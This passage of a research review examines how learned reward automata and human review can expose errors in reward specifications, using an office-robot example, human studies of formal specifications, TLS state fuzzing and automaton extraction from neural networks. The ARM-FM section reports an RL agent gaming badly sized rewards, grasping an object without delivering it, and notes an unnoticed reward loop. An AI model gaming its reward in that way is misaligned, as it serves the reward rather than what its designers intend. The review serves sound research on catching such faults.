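- four states: get coffee, serve it to a guest on the couch, then go upstairs
- five states: the same, but turn the TV on before going upstairs.

The program estimates how likely the agent is to move between each pair of combined states, where a combined state is a cell together with a stage of the task. It stops when these estimates change by less than one part in a million from one pass to the next. Abate and colleagues found that this threshold was enough in practice to recover the correct structure.

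They also gave the traces from their smallest experiment to programs from five related papers, but none of the programs learned the automaton. An older algorithm by Biermann and Feldman learned the three- and four-state automata on the smallest grid, but hadn't finished the five-state one after 150,000 seconds (almost 42 hours). For the four-state automaton, Abate and colleagues' program was faster on a 4 by 4 grid than the older algorithm on a 3 by 3 grid.

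The conditions favoured learning. Abate and colleagues chose episode lengths so that an agent moving at random would complete the task in 20 to 50 per cent of episodes. Real tasks are often much harder to complete by chance, and a bug that gives a reward only after an unusual sequence of events might never appear in such data. None of the three tasks includes a prohibition, so recovering "coffee, then upstairs" correctly is no evidence that the learner would also recover a rule about plants.

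*FORM* includes a prohibition in one of its three comparisons with hand-written machines. The agent has to visit any green checkpoint except number 12 and then reach the goal, without stepping on any of five randomly placed lava cells. Both the first-order learner and an ordinary one found correct machines that included the exception and the lava rule, although training was faster with the hand-written machine. Stepping on lava ends the episode, so the learners had direct evidence of the rule.

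The first-order learner was almost as fast as the hand-written machine on a simpler task, which was to visit all the yellow checkpoints before the goal. On the longest task, it matched the hand-written machine's performance, while the ordinary learner timed out. The ordinary machine would have needed two more states and twice as many transitions.

Besides return and convergence time, researchers measure how well a machine fits the recorded traces. For each episode, Parac and colleagues take the probability that the machine gives to the true outcome. Their threshold for relearning is an average −log(probability) of 0.6, or a typical probability of about 0.55. Like return, this measure compares the machine only with the implemented reward.

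### Errors in hand-written rewards

Outside such experiments, nobody can assume that the hand-written description is correct. The coffee task is an example. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, describes the Office World tasks as visiting certain places while avoiding the decorations. The 2026 prose description leaves out the decorations. It also gives the reward as 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, whereas a later part of the paper sets the reward for a dead end at −1. This doesn't affect the experiments, because the hand-written machine contains the rule about decorations. But someone who wrote a new machine from the 2026 prose could easily make Ada's mistake.

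Rewards for self-driving cars are also poorly documented. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications and found that only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. The missing details came from correspondence with the researchers. A reviewer needs several of these details to judge whether a rewarded loop is worth repeating or a penalty is large enough.

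In eight cases the researchers also explained how they had designed the reward, and all eight had used trial and error. They started with a weighted sum of several terms, trained an agent, and adjusted the reward until the agent's behaviour satisfied them. This process can correct only the faults that show up in training. Booth, Knox and colleagues warned in a 2023 paper that trial-and-error reward design can lead to overfitting and invalid task specifications.

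Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers also write a reward with particular situations in mind, and that it works in those situations but may fail in others. They propose that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the environment the designer had in mind, and act cautiously in new environments. For example, if Ada wrote her code for a floor with no plants on the quickest route, the fact that it doesn't mention plants would be little evidence of what she wants on a floor that has them.

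### Machines written by a language model

*ARM-FM* generates its machines from a description of the task rather than learning them from rewards. One model writes a machine, and a second model reviews it and proposes changes. The second model's instructions include checking for missing events, unreachable states, unintended loops, and reward sizes that would allow "reward hacking" (gaming). The agent then trains on the sum of the machine's rewards and the environment's rewards.

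People stepped in to correct the machines in three of the seven groups of environments that the paper lists:

- In a task with a key and a door, the first machine ignored the possibility that the agent might drop the key after picking it up.
- In a task with several rooms, the machine gave too few intermediate rewards.
- In tasks for a robot arm, the reward sizes led the agent to grasp an object without moving it to its destination. A person changed the sizes and left the events alone.

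The third fault resembles a penalty of the wrong size, because the diagram has the right events but the wrong numbers. The paper describes this fault by what the agent did. For another 1,000 tasks, a language model judged whether the machines and their label code were correct, and nobody corrected them by hand. Larger models were more reliable, and some were better at writing machines than label code.

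The finished robot-arm machine still contains a loop that pays. Moving near the object earns 0.20, grasping it earns 0.40, and letting go costs 0.40 and returns the machine to its start state. Each lap therefore earns

0.20 + 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.20.

Before discounting, completing the task directly earns 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.80 + 1.50 = 2.90 from the machine, while fifteen laps earn 3.00. The paper states that none of its machines has a loop with a positive total reward. Its proof that the machine's rewards don't change which policy is best depends on this condition.

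Agents trained with this machine still had high success rates on most of the robot tasks. Releasing and grasping the object again may take too long for the loop to be worth exploiting. Neither the critic nor the person who adjusted the rewards noticed the loop, and the agents' good results didn't reveal it. A program could find it immediately by adding up the rewards around every loop in the five-state machine.

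The machine for a Minecraft-like game has a different problem. It is supposed to reward the agent for collecting wood, stone, iron and a diamond in that order. But it lists all four rewards on transitions from the start state to the second state, and the only such transition in the machine is the one for wood. As printed, the machine gives a reward of 0.25 for wood and nothing for the rest. The trained agent still learned the whole sequence, so the program that ran may have matched rewards to events in some other way, or the printed machine may contain a copying error.

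An automaton learned from the agent's actual rewards could settle the question by showing which events the program rewarded when it ran. Comparing it with the printed automaton would reveal the mismatch even if nobody knew which was right.

Learned, human-written and model-written machines tend to go wrong in different ways:

| Origin of the machine | Errors it is prone to | Example |
|---|---|---|
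| Learned from rewards | Steps that reflect the floor plan, rules dropped to save space, copied faults in the reward | Coffee-and-mail machines learned with too small a budget |
| Written by a person | Forgotten conditions, unforeseen situations, details that nobody wrote down | Decorations missing from the 2026 description of the coffee task |
| Written by a language model | Missed events, badly sized rewards, entries that don't fit together | The robot-arm loop worth 0.20 per lap |

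These differences make comparisons useful, since a learner is unlikely to omit a rule for the same reason that a person forgets one. Comparisons don't help when both machines get an error from the same source, such as Ada forgetting about the plants. If she asked a language model for a machine that brings coffee to the office, it might add a plant rule from general knowledge, but she couldn't count on that.

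### Experiments with a known fault

Researchers could test whether a learned automaton reveals misspecification by putting a known fault into a reward, learning an automaton from it, and measuring whether the automaton helps someone find the fault. None of the experiments in Parac et al., Abate et al., *FORM* or *ARM-FM* does this, and it is unclear whether anyone else has done it.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) comes close to such a comparison in one respect, because it fixes a true reward in advance and measures how well a simulated designer recovers it. A program helps the designer by picking driving situations that are likely to expose weaknesses in the current reward. In tests that started from six different random environments, this worked better than choosing situations at random or choosing those that looked difficult. One situation that exposed a weakness was a nearly empty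 road with two human-driven vehicles, where the autonomous car crashed. The method finds faults through the car's behaviour and doesn't use an automaton.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) had people write rewards for navigating grid worlds, either for one grid at a time or for all the grids together. It measured how long they took, how well the rewards performed, and how easy people found the process. It compared ways of writing a reward, so it can't show whether an automaton helps people find a fault in an existing one.

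*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers another way to check a reward, against which automata would have to be judged. Its metric compares a person's preferences between sets of runs with the preferences that the reward implies. Ada would prefer the 10-step route around the plant, but her code gives a higher discounted return to the 6-step route over it. The metric would detect this disagreement without requiring her to read an automaton. However, the result depends on which runs she sees and whether her answers reflect what she wants. If she compares only runs in which no plant gets broken, her preferences may always agree with the reward, and the faulty code would then get a perfect score.

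## Studies of whether people can find faults in formal specifications

Without an experiment that asks people to find faults in learned automata, the closest evidence comes from studies of people checking formal specifications. These are rules for a program or robot, written in a language with an exact mathematical meaning.

### Judging rules for a capture-the-flag robot

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults to check rules for a simulated robot. Most participants were volunteers from the general public, and 13 were familiar with formal methods. The rules used signal temporal logic, which can require something to be true at every step in a time window or at least one step in it. For example, a rule might require the robot to reach a certain square within the first 10 steps and to stay out of column 4 for the first 20.

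In each case, participants saw a starting position in a grid version of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team. Blue has to bring a flag home and avoid the red agents, which never move. Participants chose one of three answers:

- valid, because every plan that follows the specification wins
- invalid, because no plan can follow it
- invalid, because a plan can follow it and still lose.

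After instructions and practice questions, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60, half of them valid. The specifications appeared as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants earned more money for more correct answers.

The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing among the three answers at random would give 33 per cent. Answering "valid" every time would give about 50 per cent, which is higher than the average participant's score.

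Participants also approved specifications more often than not, whether the specifications were valid or allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for a single winning plan and stopped when they found one. Ada could easily do the same with the three-state coffee machine. If she follows the arrows for coffee and then the office, she sees a reward of 1, and nothing prompts her to try a trace with a broken plant.

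The paper shows the accuracy for each type of specification only in a chart, but the overall average sets a limit. Participants were right on more than 50 per cent of the valid half, so to average 45.3 per cent overall they must have been right on less than

2 × 45.3 − 50 ≈ 41 per cent

of the invalid half. One reviewer would therefore misjudge at least 59 of every 100 faulty specifications. Not all of these would pass, because the researchers also counted an answer as wrong if the participant rejected the specification for the wrong reason.

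Participants' confidence barely indicated which judgements were correct. On average, they were only 0.09 standard deviations more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 people familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat higher and were very confident, but they were no more confident when they were right.

Participants preferred the English text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder either, although all the specifications tested were short, with 17 to 49 symbols. Siu told MIT News (2023) that they were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

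### Making reviewers produce examples

If people approve a specification after finding one plan that works, it might help to make them look for more. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tested this with 55 people and a simpler game. A blue agent has to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, in one of three groups:

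- A control group only gave answers.
- A second group had to draw example routes that followed the specification. They needed three winning routes to call it valid, or one losing route to call it invalid.
- A third group did the same, and a program rejected any route that broke the specification.

The groups scored 62, 66 and 67 per cent, averaging 65 per cent overall. These differences in score were not statistically significant, but drawing routes increased the time people took from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40.

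The study was too small to rule out a useful gain. Hurley and colleagues left out eight people who had given up and analysed four others separately, leaving about 14 per group. A rough 95 per cent interval for the benefit of drawing routes with feedback, calculated from the averages and standard deviations, runs from −6 to +16 points. Larger studies are possible, since Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019) tested how well 215 participants understood three specification languages.

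In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the routes that participants drew broke the specification. Among people shown a faulty specification, those who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that followed it than those who correctly rejected it. Some participants thus understood the rules well enough to produce winning routes but missed the losing one, while others reached the right answer using a route that the rules did not allow.

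The rise from 45 to 65 per cent between the two experiments doesn't show that people got better at finding faults.

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 55 |
| Judgements per person | 30 | 10 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Symbols per specification | 17–49 | 43–97 |
| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |

Both averages are 12 to 15 points above random guessing. In the first experiment, but not the second, people could also lose a point by rejecting a specification for the wrong reason. The experiments also used different games, and only the second average excludes people who gave up.

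The second experiment did not find a significant bias towards approval. If its participants were as accurate on faulty specifications as on valid ones, one reviewer would pass about 35 of every 100 faulty specifications. If three independent reviewers could each reject a specification, only 0.35³ ≈ 4 per cent of faulty ones would pass, but the panel would also reject 1 − 0.65³ ≈ 73 per cent of valid ones. A majority vote by the three would be right only 72 per cent of the time.

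Real reviewers are not independent, because some faults are hard for everyone. On one question in the second experiment, only 32 per cent of answers were correct. A majority of three reviewers with that accuracy would be right 24 per cent of the time, so adding reviewers would make the result worse.

### Untested claims and misread formulas

Researchers had rarely checked whether people could use such specifications. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with words such as "interpretable", and found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social-science research in support, and none of the 25 tested the claim on anyone except its authors.

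The survey did not cover reward machines, but work on them makes similar claims. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2020) says its automata make it easier for a practitioner to reason about what an agent is learning. But the agent answers the learner's queries, by exploring the environment.

Even very short formulas can mislead people who know the notation. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied several populations over two years and found recurring mistakes in linear temporal logic, a related language that describes sequences of steps without numerical time windows. A quiz in the slides for *Little Tricky Logic* includes examples:

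- The formula "Red" applies only to the first step, but some people accept a trace in which red comes on later.
- "Eventually red and eventually green" allows either order, but some people reject a trace in which green comes first.

Another common mistake is to assume that "red until blue" requires red to be off when blue comes on. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to a version of the logic for traces that end, as an agent's episodes do, and found problems there too.

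A state diagram would prevent some of these mistakes. An automaton that accepts red and green in either order has a separate path for each order. But the convention of leaving out loops could cause a mistake like the first one. In Ada's diagram, an arrow marked "office" means the machine waits until the agent reaches the office, but a newcomer might think the office has to come next.

Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the part of Greenman's data in which people judged whether a single trace satisfied a formula. These people did better than the capture-the-flag participants, but they had training and only two possible answers. They found it harder to recognise a trace that broke the formula than one that satisfied it.

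### From logic formulas to state diagrams

None of these experiments used a diagram of a task automaton, and there are reasons to expect better results with one. The capture-the-flag participants had to combine coordinates, time windows and the positions of other agents in their heads. A person reading a reward machine can find the current state and follow one arrow per label. The state also records what has happened so far.

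In another way, Ada's job is harder, because she has to supply the goal herself, whereas the researchers told the participants exactly what counted as winning. Her mistake was to forget part of the goal. She also has to consider every trace the machine allows, just as the participants had to consider every plan.

Some studies have examined how well people read state machines. In *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages*, Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson tested six features of notation on twelve graduate students, half computer scientists and half aerospace engineers. One test used a machine from an aircraft's flight management system. It has only four states, but its English version lists 16 scenarios that lead into them, many with several conditions, so the number of states is a poor guide to how hard such a machine is to check.

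The engineers were about as accurate as the computer scientists but took almost four hours, compared with about three. Zimmerman and colleagues had expected the engineers' knowledge of aircraft to help them, but concluded that familiarity with state machines mattered more. This suggests that someone who knows an office well may still be slow to check a reward machine for it. The students answered questions about what the specification contained and how to change it, but did not have to judge whether it was the right specification.

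Zimmerman and colleagues are more optimistic about expert reviewers. In their experience with complex systems, experts find the most significant errors and omissions, while automated tools are better at tedious checks and mathematical properties. These experts knew their systems well, and learning some formal languages took them three to six months. This evidence comes from practice, not a controlled comparison, but unlike the game experiments, it concerns real specifications.

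Other experiments give little evidence that the type of diagram makes a large difference. In *Comparing Comprehensibility of Modelling Languages for Specifying Behavioural Requirements*, Liebel and Tichy (2015) gave 22 students requirements drawn either as timed automata or as sequence diagrams, which show messages in order much as a trace does. Understanding did not differ significantly, though the students with sequence diagrams finished more answers in the time allowed. In another experiment, 84 students derived test cases from diagrams. Activity diagrams, which resemble flow charts, were easier to understand than state machines but led to more errors.

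### How much a compact machine contains

A learned machine with four states may look small because its drawing summarises a much larger table. In the definition that Parać and colleagues use, each of Office World's eight labels can be present or absent, so each state has to cover 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and four states need 4 × 256 = 1,024 table entries. Ada's tables were small because they had only three labels and allowed at most one per cell. With the same restriction, eight labels would give nine possible readings, and four states would need 36 entries.

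Labeling the arrows with formulas makes the full table manageable. In the original coffee task, where breaking a decoration means failure, four formulas cover all 256 combinations from the start state.

| Labels read in "start" | Next state | Combinations covered |
|---|---|---|
| coffee, no office, no decoration | has coffee | 32 |
| coffee and office, no decoration | done | 32 |
| decoration | failed | 128 |
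| no coffee, no decoration | start | 64 |

The first formula covers 32 combinations because it fixes three labels and leaves the other five free, and 2⁵ = 32.

Omitting one condition from a formula can change many entries. From "has coffee", the correct arrow to "done" requires the office and no decoration, which covers 64 combinations. Without the condition about decorations, the arrow covers 128, and in each of the extra 64 the agent gets its reward while stepping on a decoration. The faulty formula, "office", is also shorter. It accepts any combination of the other seven labels, but a reader may assume it means the office and nothing else, much as some people assume that red is off when blue comes on.

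Each added label doubles the table, so four states with ten labels would give 4,096 entries. *FORM* notes that ordinary learning also quickly becomes infeasible as the number of states, labels or alternative conditions grows. Designers therefore have a reason to keep the list of labels short, but a short list can hide a missing rule.

### Reviewing example traces

A reviewer can look at traces and the rewards they earn instead of studying the whole machine. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example runs alongside the rules, but the follow-up experiment suggests that the choice of examples matters.

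Ada's faulty coffee machine illustrates why. Each step of a trace can read coffee, office, plant or no label, so there are 4³ = 64 traces of three steps. Her machine rewards ten of them, but only two of those are wrong: (coffee, plant, office) and (plant, coffee, office). If she looked at three of the ten at random, she would have a 53 per cent chance of seeing at least one wrong trace. If she chose the examples herself, she would probably choose deliveries that avoid the plant and see neither wrong trace.

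A program could list all ten rewarded traces and have a person mark those that should not earn a reward. This quickly becomes tedious, because four steps allow 67 rewarded traces, 23 of them wrong. If Ada has written a second machine, the program can show her one trace that the two machines reward differently. Hurley and colleagues suggest that a program show people edge cases that only just satisfy the specification, which doesn't require a second machine. Neither experiment tested examples chosen by a program.

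People can also search for bad examples on purpose. One of Hurley's participants imagined that the robot was trying to get caught, and checked whether the rules would let it. Ada could likewise imagine an agent that tries to break plants and still get the reward. Both research teams suggest that people who look for broken rules at work, such as auditors or lawyers, might be better reviewers than experts in formal methods, but they haven't tested this.

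*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes showing formulas as timelines, with short explanations that link each part of a formula to the requirement it came from. English text alone did not help in the capture-the-flag experiment. Links to the requirements could do more, because a requirement about plants would stand out if no part of the formula matched it, but they wouldn't help if nobody had written that requirement down.

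### Asking about one rule at a time

A reviewer knows what to look for when the question is narrower. If Ada is asked whether the machine is correct, she might find one good delivery and approve it. She has to look for a bad case when the question is whether the agent can break a plant and still earn a reward, and one such trace is enough to answer it.

The evidence for this procedure is indirect. Participants in Greenman's data did better at judging one trace than the capture-the-flag participants did at judging all plans at once. But Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of a specification's length or nesting, so splitting it into shorter pieces may not help by itself. People can misread even a one-word formula, as they did with "Red". A question in ordinary language about what the agent may do would avoid that notation, and a program could look up the answer in the machine.

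Someone still has to think of the rule, but a program could help by generating a question about what each label should do. For the coffee task in Office World, it could generate eight questions of the form "If the agent meets a decoration before delivering the coffee, should it still get the reward?" Ada would then only have to recognise that decorations matter, which is easier than remembering them unprompted. The questions would not cover events without labels, and because each is about a single label, they would miss rules about combinations or repeated events.

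### Choosing between two machines

Siu and colleagues also propose showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid. This might weaken the bias towards approval, because the reviewer can't approve them all.

Research on home automation provides the best evidence on comparing candidates. In an online experiment, 107 people compared trigger-action programs, which are made of simple rules such as "if the door opens, turn on the light". Some saw only how the text of the rules differed, while others used interfaces that highlighted differences in what the programs did or in their general properties. In complex situations, people using those interfaces were better at selecting the program that matched a given goal. This supports showing Ada the trace on which two machines disagree, rather than only their diagrams side by side.

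But the participants had a stated goal, and the interfaces could show them differences relevant to that goal. If Ada compares two machines that the learner inferred from the same faulty reward, both may lack a plant rule. The program would have to create a useful alternative, for instance by adding the condition "no plant broken so far" to the arrow that rewards a delivery. Ada could then choose between a machine that rewards (coffee, plant, office) and one that doesn't.

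### Letting people edit the machine or teach the learner

If Ada finds the fault, she could correct the learned machine and train the agent on the new version, but she could also make a mistake in the edit. Zimmerman and colleagues rank changing a specification as the hardest of their four types of question, above finding a part, understanding the notation and predicting what the system will do. In one of their questions, the reader must add a condition to a mode that five different scenarios can trigger, and adding it to only one scenario leaves the change incomplete.

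The coffee machine has a small version of this problem. Suppose Ada adds an arrow from "has coffee" to a new "failed" state for broken plants, but forgets to add one from "start". The machine now gives no reward for (coffee, plant, office) but still rewards (plant, coffee, office). She could catch this by running a program before and after the edit to find rewarded traces that contain a plant.

A study of home-automation rules also suggests that people need tools to find and fix faults. Thirty people spent a total of 84 hours debugging such rules in a simulated home. They often could not fix the faulty programs without extra support, but two purpose-built tools helped them overcome many of the obstacles. The person who adjusted the robot-arm rewards in the *ARM-FM* experiments likewise corrected one fault but left a loop that yields reward.

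Ada could instead answer queries while the learner builds the machine. Hsiung and colleagues designed Remap to rely mostly on comparisons because people find it easier to compare two sequences than to score each one. But Ada would also have to check the complete automata that Remap proposes, which is close to the task that participants in both experiments found difficult. Suppose Remap proposes five faulty automata before the right one, and Ada has an independent 0.35 probability of wrongly accepting each. She would reject all five only about 12 per cent of the time (0.65⁵).

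Mistakes in the comparisons can also spread to other sequences. Remap stores an unknown value for each sequence and uses Ada's answers as constraints on those values. If she calls two sequences equally good, the program merges them into a group whose members must all have the same value. Suppose she overlooks the plant and says that (coffee, office) and (coffee, plant, office) are equally good. Every sequence already grouped with either one must then have that same value, and no machine that fits her answers can give the two deliveries different values.

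Some mistakes would cause a contradiction. If Ada prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of values can fit her answers, and a program could prompt her to reconsider. But if she overlooks plants every time, her answers are consistent, so the program would find no contradiction and would not prompt her again.

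## Automata learned from deployed software and trained networks

Researchers in computer security and software engineering have worked on a problem like Ada's for more than twenty years. They learn an automaton from a working program and use it to look for the program's faults, even though the automaton copies those faults. They have found many real faults this way, but they always had some idea of correct behaviour that did not come from the program.

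### State machines of encrypted connections

TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol that encrypts connections to secure websites. Before a client and a server send data, they complete a handshake in which they exchange hello messages, agree on keys, signal that they are switching to encryption, and send a "finished" message with a checksum of the handshake so far. A program that accepts these messages in the wrong order may leave the connection open to attack.

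De Ruiter and Poll (2015), in *Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations*, learned state machines from nine TLS implementations by sending them messages and recording the replies. The learner repeats three steps:

1. It sends the program many sequences of messages, resetting it each time.
2. It builds a state machine that gives the same replies.
3. It searches for a sequence on which the machine and the program disagree, and goes back to step 1 if it finds one.

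The search in step 3 is guaranteed to find any disagreement only if the program has at most two more states than the machine. Learning a server took between six minutes and just over eight hours.

De Ruiter and Poll found new security flaws in three of the nine implementations:

- The machine for GnuTLS had 12 states, while a later, corrected version had 7. Some of the extra states formed a second copy of the handshake, which a client entered by sending a "heartbeat" (a message that keeps a connection alive) too early. The heartbeat erased the server's record of the handshake. If the client erased its own record at the same moment, the handshake succeeded with no check on the earlier messages.
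- The machine for Java's TLS library had a second path to the exchange of data. On this path the client never announced the switch to encryption, and the server accepted unencrypted data.
- In the machine for OpenSSL, an odd error message pointed to the flaw. If the client repeated its announcement after the handshake, the server began to use the same keys in both directions.

The number of states was not a reliable sign of a flaw. The machine for the Java library had nine states both before and after the library's developers fixed the flaw.

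De Ruiter and Poll had no reference machine to compare the learned machines with. The TLS standards are written in English prose, which leaves room for interpretation, and every implementation produced a different machine. The researchers relied on their knowledge of the protocol and the rule that a security program should do nothing superfluous. They looked for extra paths to the exchange of data, then for unnecessary states and strange replies. These were easy to see, but it was harder to work out whether an attacker could exploit them.

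The Java flaw resembles Ada's mistake because in both cases the program fails to require something. The Java flaw stood out because a client that skips the announcement takes a different path through the machine. When an agent breaks a plant, however, Ada's three-state machine stays in the same state.

A TLS reviewer would be suspicious of that too, since an unexpected message should normally end the connection. But in an office, most events are irrelevant to the task, so if Ada flagged every label her machine ignores, most of the warnings would be false alarms.

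She could bring her task closer to TLS by making rejection the default, so that the agent loses its reward if it meets any label she has not listed as harmless. The agent would then learn to avoid the plants even if she forgot about them, provided it had a plant detector. If she forgot to list the mail, the agent would take needless detours around it, which is a safer mistake and one she might notice.

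The TLS experiments also depended on a program that translated between real messages and the learner's labels, much as a labelling function does. This translator caused a misleading result for OpenSSL. Every handshake failed after a client had sent two greetings, but only because the translator and OpenSSL calculated the checksum over different messages. De Ruiter and Poll also had to leave out heartbeats when learning OpenSSL, because it saved up early heartbeats and answered them all after the handshake, which no finite machine can reproduce. They add that their method would miss a backdoor that opens after the same message arrives 100 times. Ada's learner could similarly miss a bug that needs a long sequence of events.

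Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *A Messy State of the Union*, tested TLS programs at about the same time. They built a reference machine by hand, rather than learning one, and used it to generate test sequences. Both teams found the Java flaw, but their lists of flaws differed, partly because their tools covered different features of TLS. So finding several faults with a learned machine is no evidence that no others remain.

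### Checking 1,304 machines automatically

In *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*, Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to servers on the public internet. They started with 7,337 domains whose owners invite security research and obtained state machines for 1,304 of them. The machines averaged 21 states, with a maximum of 39, and had 40 to 60 possible inputs, so the researchers wrote a program to check them.

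The program begins with message sequences that the TLS standards allow and marks the states and transitions that these sequences use. It then flags transitions that leave the marked part without ending the connection, and transitions that lead back into the marked part. Finally, it tries suspicious sequences on the real server to check that the fault isn't just an error in the learned machine. Ada's replay of a faulty trace in the simulator has the same purpose.

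A list of allowed sequences can expose a fault nobody had anticipated. An earlier tool, SMBugFinder, instead searches for known bugs stored as small automata, and Maehren and colleagues point out that it may miss new ones. Ada has the same choice: she can write a complete intended machine or check individual rules.

The program found that 465 of the domains, or 36 per cent, ignored messages that they should have rejected. Serious faults were much rarer:

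- Eleven domains accepted two greetings and used both to set up the connection, but included only the second in the checksum. An attacker could send the first greeting and add settings that the real client never asked for.
- Two domains gave different replies to two kinds of damaged message, which can allow an attacker to decrypt data.

The researchers had to run further tests by hand to establish what the flagged behaviour meant. For example, 43 domains tolerated data in the middle of a handshake. The researchers sent half of a web request during the handshake and the other half afterwards. No server answered, so the early data probably never reached the website's software.

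Real servers also reply inconsistently, because of network delays or because several machines share one address. When a reply contradicted an earlier one, the program repeated the query seven times and kept the most common answer. Learning could not finish without this step, but it could hide a rare fault, much as averaging rewards can hide a rare reward.

### Mining rules from programs that may break them

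Many software libraries have no published standard as detailed as the one for TLS. In *Mining Specifications*, Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002) tried to recover the rules for using a library from recorded runs of programs that use it. They called this specification mining, and their formal statement of the problem includes a version of the argument about Ada and Ben.

If recorded traces may contain mistakes, any set of them could occur whatever the correct traces are, so the recordings alone give no basis for choosing one automaton over another. Ammons and colleagues therefore assumed that common behaviour is usually correct. Their program learned an automaton with a weight on each transition, then removed the transitions that a typical trace was unlikely to use.

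One test of the method used a rule from X11, a system for displaying windows. When a user selects some text, the program that claims ownership of the selection must pass on the time of the event that prompted the claim, such as a mouse click. The miner could not find this rule when it learned from all the programs, because several of them broke the rule.

An expert then added the programs one at a time, checking each against the automaton mined so far:

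| Result of the check | Programs |
|---|---|
| Starting program, which the expert accepted | 1 |
| Fitted the automaton, so needed no inspection | 4 |
| Did not fit, but the expert found that it followed the rule | 6 |
| Did not fit, and the expert found that it broke the rule | 5 |

The expert used a written manual to decide which programs broke the rule. Two of the five programs had bugs. The other three used the selection mechanism for a purpose the manual did not cover, so the exercise also exposed a gap in it. The final automaton had six states and closely matched the written rule.

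The assumption about common behaviour is much weaker for rewards. Different people wrote the X11 programs, so a mistake in one might be absent from the rest, whereas Ada's code scores every episode, so its mistake affects all of them. Training makes this worse, because the agent learns to take the route over the plant and eventually almost every recorded delivery breaks a plant. A miner that treats common behaviour as correct would then include breaking a plant in its specification of the task. Rewards written separately by several people for the same task would be more like the X11 programs, provided that those people didn't all fail to account for the plants.

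Ammons (2003), in *Strauss*, extended the work to 17 rules and used them to find 61 bugs in widely distributed programs. What counted as a bug often depended on judgement:

- Two were errors that would be wrong in any program.
- Nineteen broke a convention for communication between programs.
- Forty wasted memory or other resources badly enough that Ammons thought them worth reporting.

Seven programs broke the rule about selected text, and comments in five of them showed that the programmers knew it. Two developers who replied to the bug reports objected to the rule itself, because some legitimate claims don't follow any event. Even with a manual, people may disagree about whether a program or its specification is at fault.

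The final version of the rule included a source of event times that the manual's list lacked, and Ammons doubted he would have thought of it without the tool. This is good evidence that a learned automaton can reveal an omission in what a person wrote. However, the recordings contained the omitted behaviour, whereas nothing in Ada's rewards depends on the plants.

### Sorting good traces from bad

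When recordings contain errors, somebody has to sort the good traces from the bad, and there may be thousands. Ammons's tool Cable groups traces that use the same transitions of an automaton. The reviewer looks at a summary of a group and labels all its traces good or bad. If the group contains both, the reviewer opens the smaller groups inside it. The reviewer can then inspect an automaton built only from the good traces. *Debugging Temporal Specifications with Concept Analysis* (2003) reports that this took, on average, less than a third as many decisions as going through every trace. In one case, it reduced 224 decisions to 28.

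This could help Ada. Her three-state machine rewards 67 four-label traces. The 23 that should earn nothing all use the plant loop at "start" or the one at "has coffee", and the other 44 use neither. Two groups therefore contain all the bad traces and no good ones, so she could reject the bad traces with two decisions. This works even though the machine has no plant rule, as long as the program treats the loops as transitions.

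Cable's grouping works only if good and bad traces use different transitions, so it would not help without a plant detector. Ada also has to recognise that a delivery over a plant is bad, whereas Ben would rightly label the same groups good.

### Faults in trained neural networks

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) learned automata from recurrent networks instead of ordinary programs. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers that serves as its memory. The networks in this study accepted or rejected each sequence after reading all of it.

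The learner used L*, the algorithm behind the TLS experiments, to query the trained network. To search for errors in the learned automaton, the program built a second, coarser automaton by grouping similar values of the network's memory. When the two automata gave different results for a sequence, the program ran the network on it to determine whether the learned automaton was wrong or the groups were too coarse. Every error the search reported was therefore real, and every state in the final automaton was justified by some input.

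One network trained to recognise simple email addresses scored perfectly on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random testing found no new errors in 400 seconds. Another network, trained on about 44,600 examples to recognise balanced brackets, also had a perfect score, but the search found an unbalanced sequence that it accepted.

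The researchers found the faults in the email network by looking at individual sequences, not by reading the automaton. The largest automaton the learner proposed had 134 states and did barely better than guessing on the training examples. Extraction worked best on networks that had learned a simple language correctly. In 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated languages, it recovered exactly the language used for training.

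Weiss and colleagues regard a large automaton and a search that never finishes as signs of a badly trained network. These signs could also be useful when the reward is itself a network, but they would not reveal a forgotten rule. The automaton that ignores plants has three states and the intended one has four, so Ada's mistake makes the automaton smaller and easier to extract.

A sequence such as "25.net" is easy to judge because everybody knows roughly what an email address looks like. Ada can just as easily judge a delivery over a broken plant if somebody shows it to her. The researchers also had an exact definition of the language, so a program could confirm every error. If Ada hasn't written down what she intends, she has to judge each sequence herself.

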